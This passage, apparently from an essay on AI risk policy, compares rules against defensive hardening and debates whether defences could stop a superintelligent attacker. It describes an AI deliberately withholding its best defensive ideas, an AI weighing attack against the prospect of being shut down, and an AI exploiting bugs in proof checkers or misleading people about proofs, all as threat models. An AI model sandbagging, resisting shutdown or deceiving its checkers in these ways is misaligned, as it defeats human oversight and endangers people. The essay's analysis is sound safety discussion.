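| Rule takes effect after two years and lasts | 30% | 26% |
| Same rule lapses after five years in force | 37.5% | 32% |
| Hardening takes six years | 40% | 34% |
| Hardening takes four years | 35% | 30% |
| Lasting rule, plus hardening that takes four years | 22.5% | 20% |

A lasting rule is the best single measure because it protects people for eight of the ten years. If it lapses, it protects them for only five, which is better than slow hardening but worse than fast hardening. A rule that lapses and hardening do equally well when hardening takes five years. A donor who believes that laws are fragile and that AI will speed up engineering should therefore fund defences, and one who believes the opposite should fund advocacy, even if they agree completely about the danger.

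The table's figures also hold only if both projects succeed. A lasting rule lowers the sum by 20 points and six-year hardening lowers it by ten, so a grant for the rule is the better choice only if it has more than a 50% chance of getting the rule adopted. Against four-year hardening, it would need more than a 75% chance. Few campaigns for a federal law have odds that high, although a campaign may also cost far less than hardening a country's infrastructure.

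The timing of the danger can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the annual risk is 2% for the first five years and 8% for the next five, for the same total of 50%. The rule that lapses after year seven now cuts that total by 11 points, because three of its five years fall in the safer period, while six-year hardening cuts it by 16. If most of the danger came early, the rule would reduce risk by much more than the hardening.

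The model could fail because each approach can worsen the risk that the other tries to reduce. A rule can hamper defenders, for instance by denying security researchers the best AI. If it halved the attacker's chance but raised the chance that defences fail from 50% to 100%, the risk would stay at 5%. Hardening can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for finding software flaws also show attackers where to strike. If such a tool halved the failure rate but doubled the attacker's chance to 20%, the risk would again stay at 5%.

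Halving the number of potential attackers might also reduce the risk by less than the model assumes. For the worst technologies, Bostrom thinks it plausible that the reduction would be only 5% or 10%, because a handful of attackers might be enough to cause mass destruction.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the percentages themselves. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody has similar past events or a precise theory from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, so such numbers are personal judgments that differ enormously. They are right that no evidence supports the 5%. Doubling or halving the starting risk would not change the ranking of single measures, but the ranking still assumes that both measures are equally effective.

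### When the AI is the attacker

The model fits a person who gets hold of a dangerous capability, but not a superintelligent system acting on its own, because that system already has the capability and may also have helped build the defences.

Buterin nevertheless thinks that defences could hold. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and then triggers them with a chemical spray. He argues that constant air monitoring would probably detect the diseases first. For a defence to succeed, he says, local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must not be able to hack all their systems at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist.

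He expects computer security to favour defenders in the end, because developers will use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it. He wants people to have a local AI that is loyal to them, so that anyone facing a superintelligent persuader has the help of a slightly weaker AI. It might be enough for the politicians, officials and programmers who make the key decisions to have one. He also thinks the defences need not be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position would hesitate to attack if the attack was likely to fail even partly.

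This kind of deterrence depends on what the AI has to lose. It might work on a system that expects to keep its position, but much less well on one that expects its developer to shut it down next month.

Kokotajlo's main reply is that the loyal advisers may not exist. In his scenario, nobody has learned to make AI loyal to anyone, so a personal adviser could share the faults of the system it is supposed to resist. Abram Demski added that the best AIs, which are allied with each other in the scenario, would develop the defensive technologies. They could fail to produce any that would hinder them, or produce poor versions. Having more companies might not help, because they would train their models by similar methods on similar data.

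Tom Davidson suggested that a company could catch this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list. A good idea that the AI had left out would be grounds for suspicion, and the company could train the model not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that the company's staff would agree on what they had found. He pointed out that OpenAI doesn't do everything outside experts would recommend to prevent a concentration of power, and most people don't take this as proof of bad intent. An AI could likewise pursue plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that mattered.

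They also disagreed about how far behind a trustworthy AI could be without losing. Kokotajlo thought that one six months behind would probably lose. Davidson replied that an AI takeover would require years of building factories and robots, so six months might be tolerable. Buterin's own remarks support Kokotajlo here. He told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs improve at the same exponential rate, the leader's advantage stays proportionally the same, but if better AIs improve faster, even a small lead keeps growing. He said a balance among many AIs could be very unstable.

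Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the problem will arise. They expect companies to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and they treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. The protections they want against human attackers, such as secure infrastructure, would also limit the damage from a misaligned system. The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against their view, since it happened during the testing that was supposed to reveal such behaviour. It also partly supports their view, because people noticed the break-in and the damage was limited.

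They admit that their approach could backfire. Releasing open models, making AI widely available for defence and dividing authority among many regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still go ahead, but cautiously and ready to change course. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from the safety side, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

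The safety critics have the better argument here. If the most capable AIs are all misaligned and people trust them to build the defences, more spending on defence won't help much. Buterin nearly concedes this when he writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. Delay would solve the problem only if researchers used the time to learn how to make AI trustworthy. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned should not be the only plan, and that treating all open-source AI as bad is becoming riskier.

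Defences remain useful against weaker systems, and against a strong one if people can check the defences without trusting whoever built them. Anyone with a particle counter can test an air filter. A small program can check a mathematical proof that software is secure, even if an AI wrote the proof. Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, warned that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what the proof means. That risk is a reason to build and test the checkers before such a system exists.
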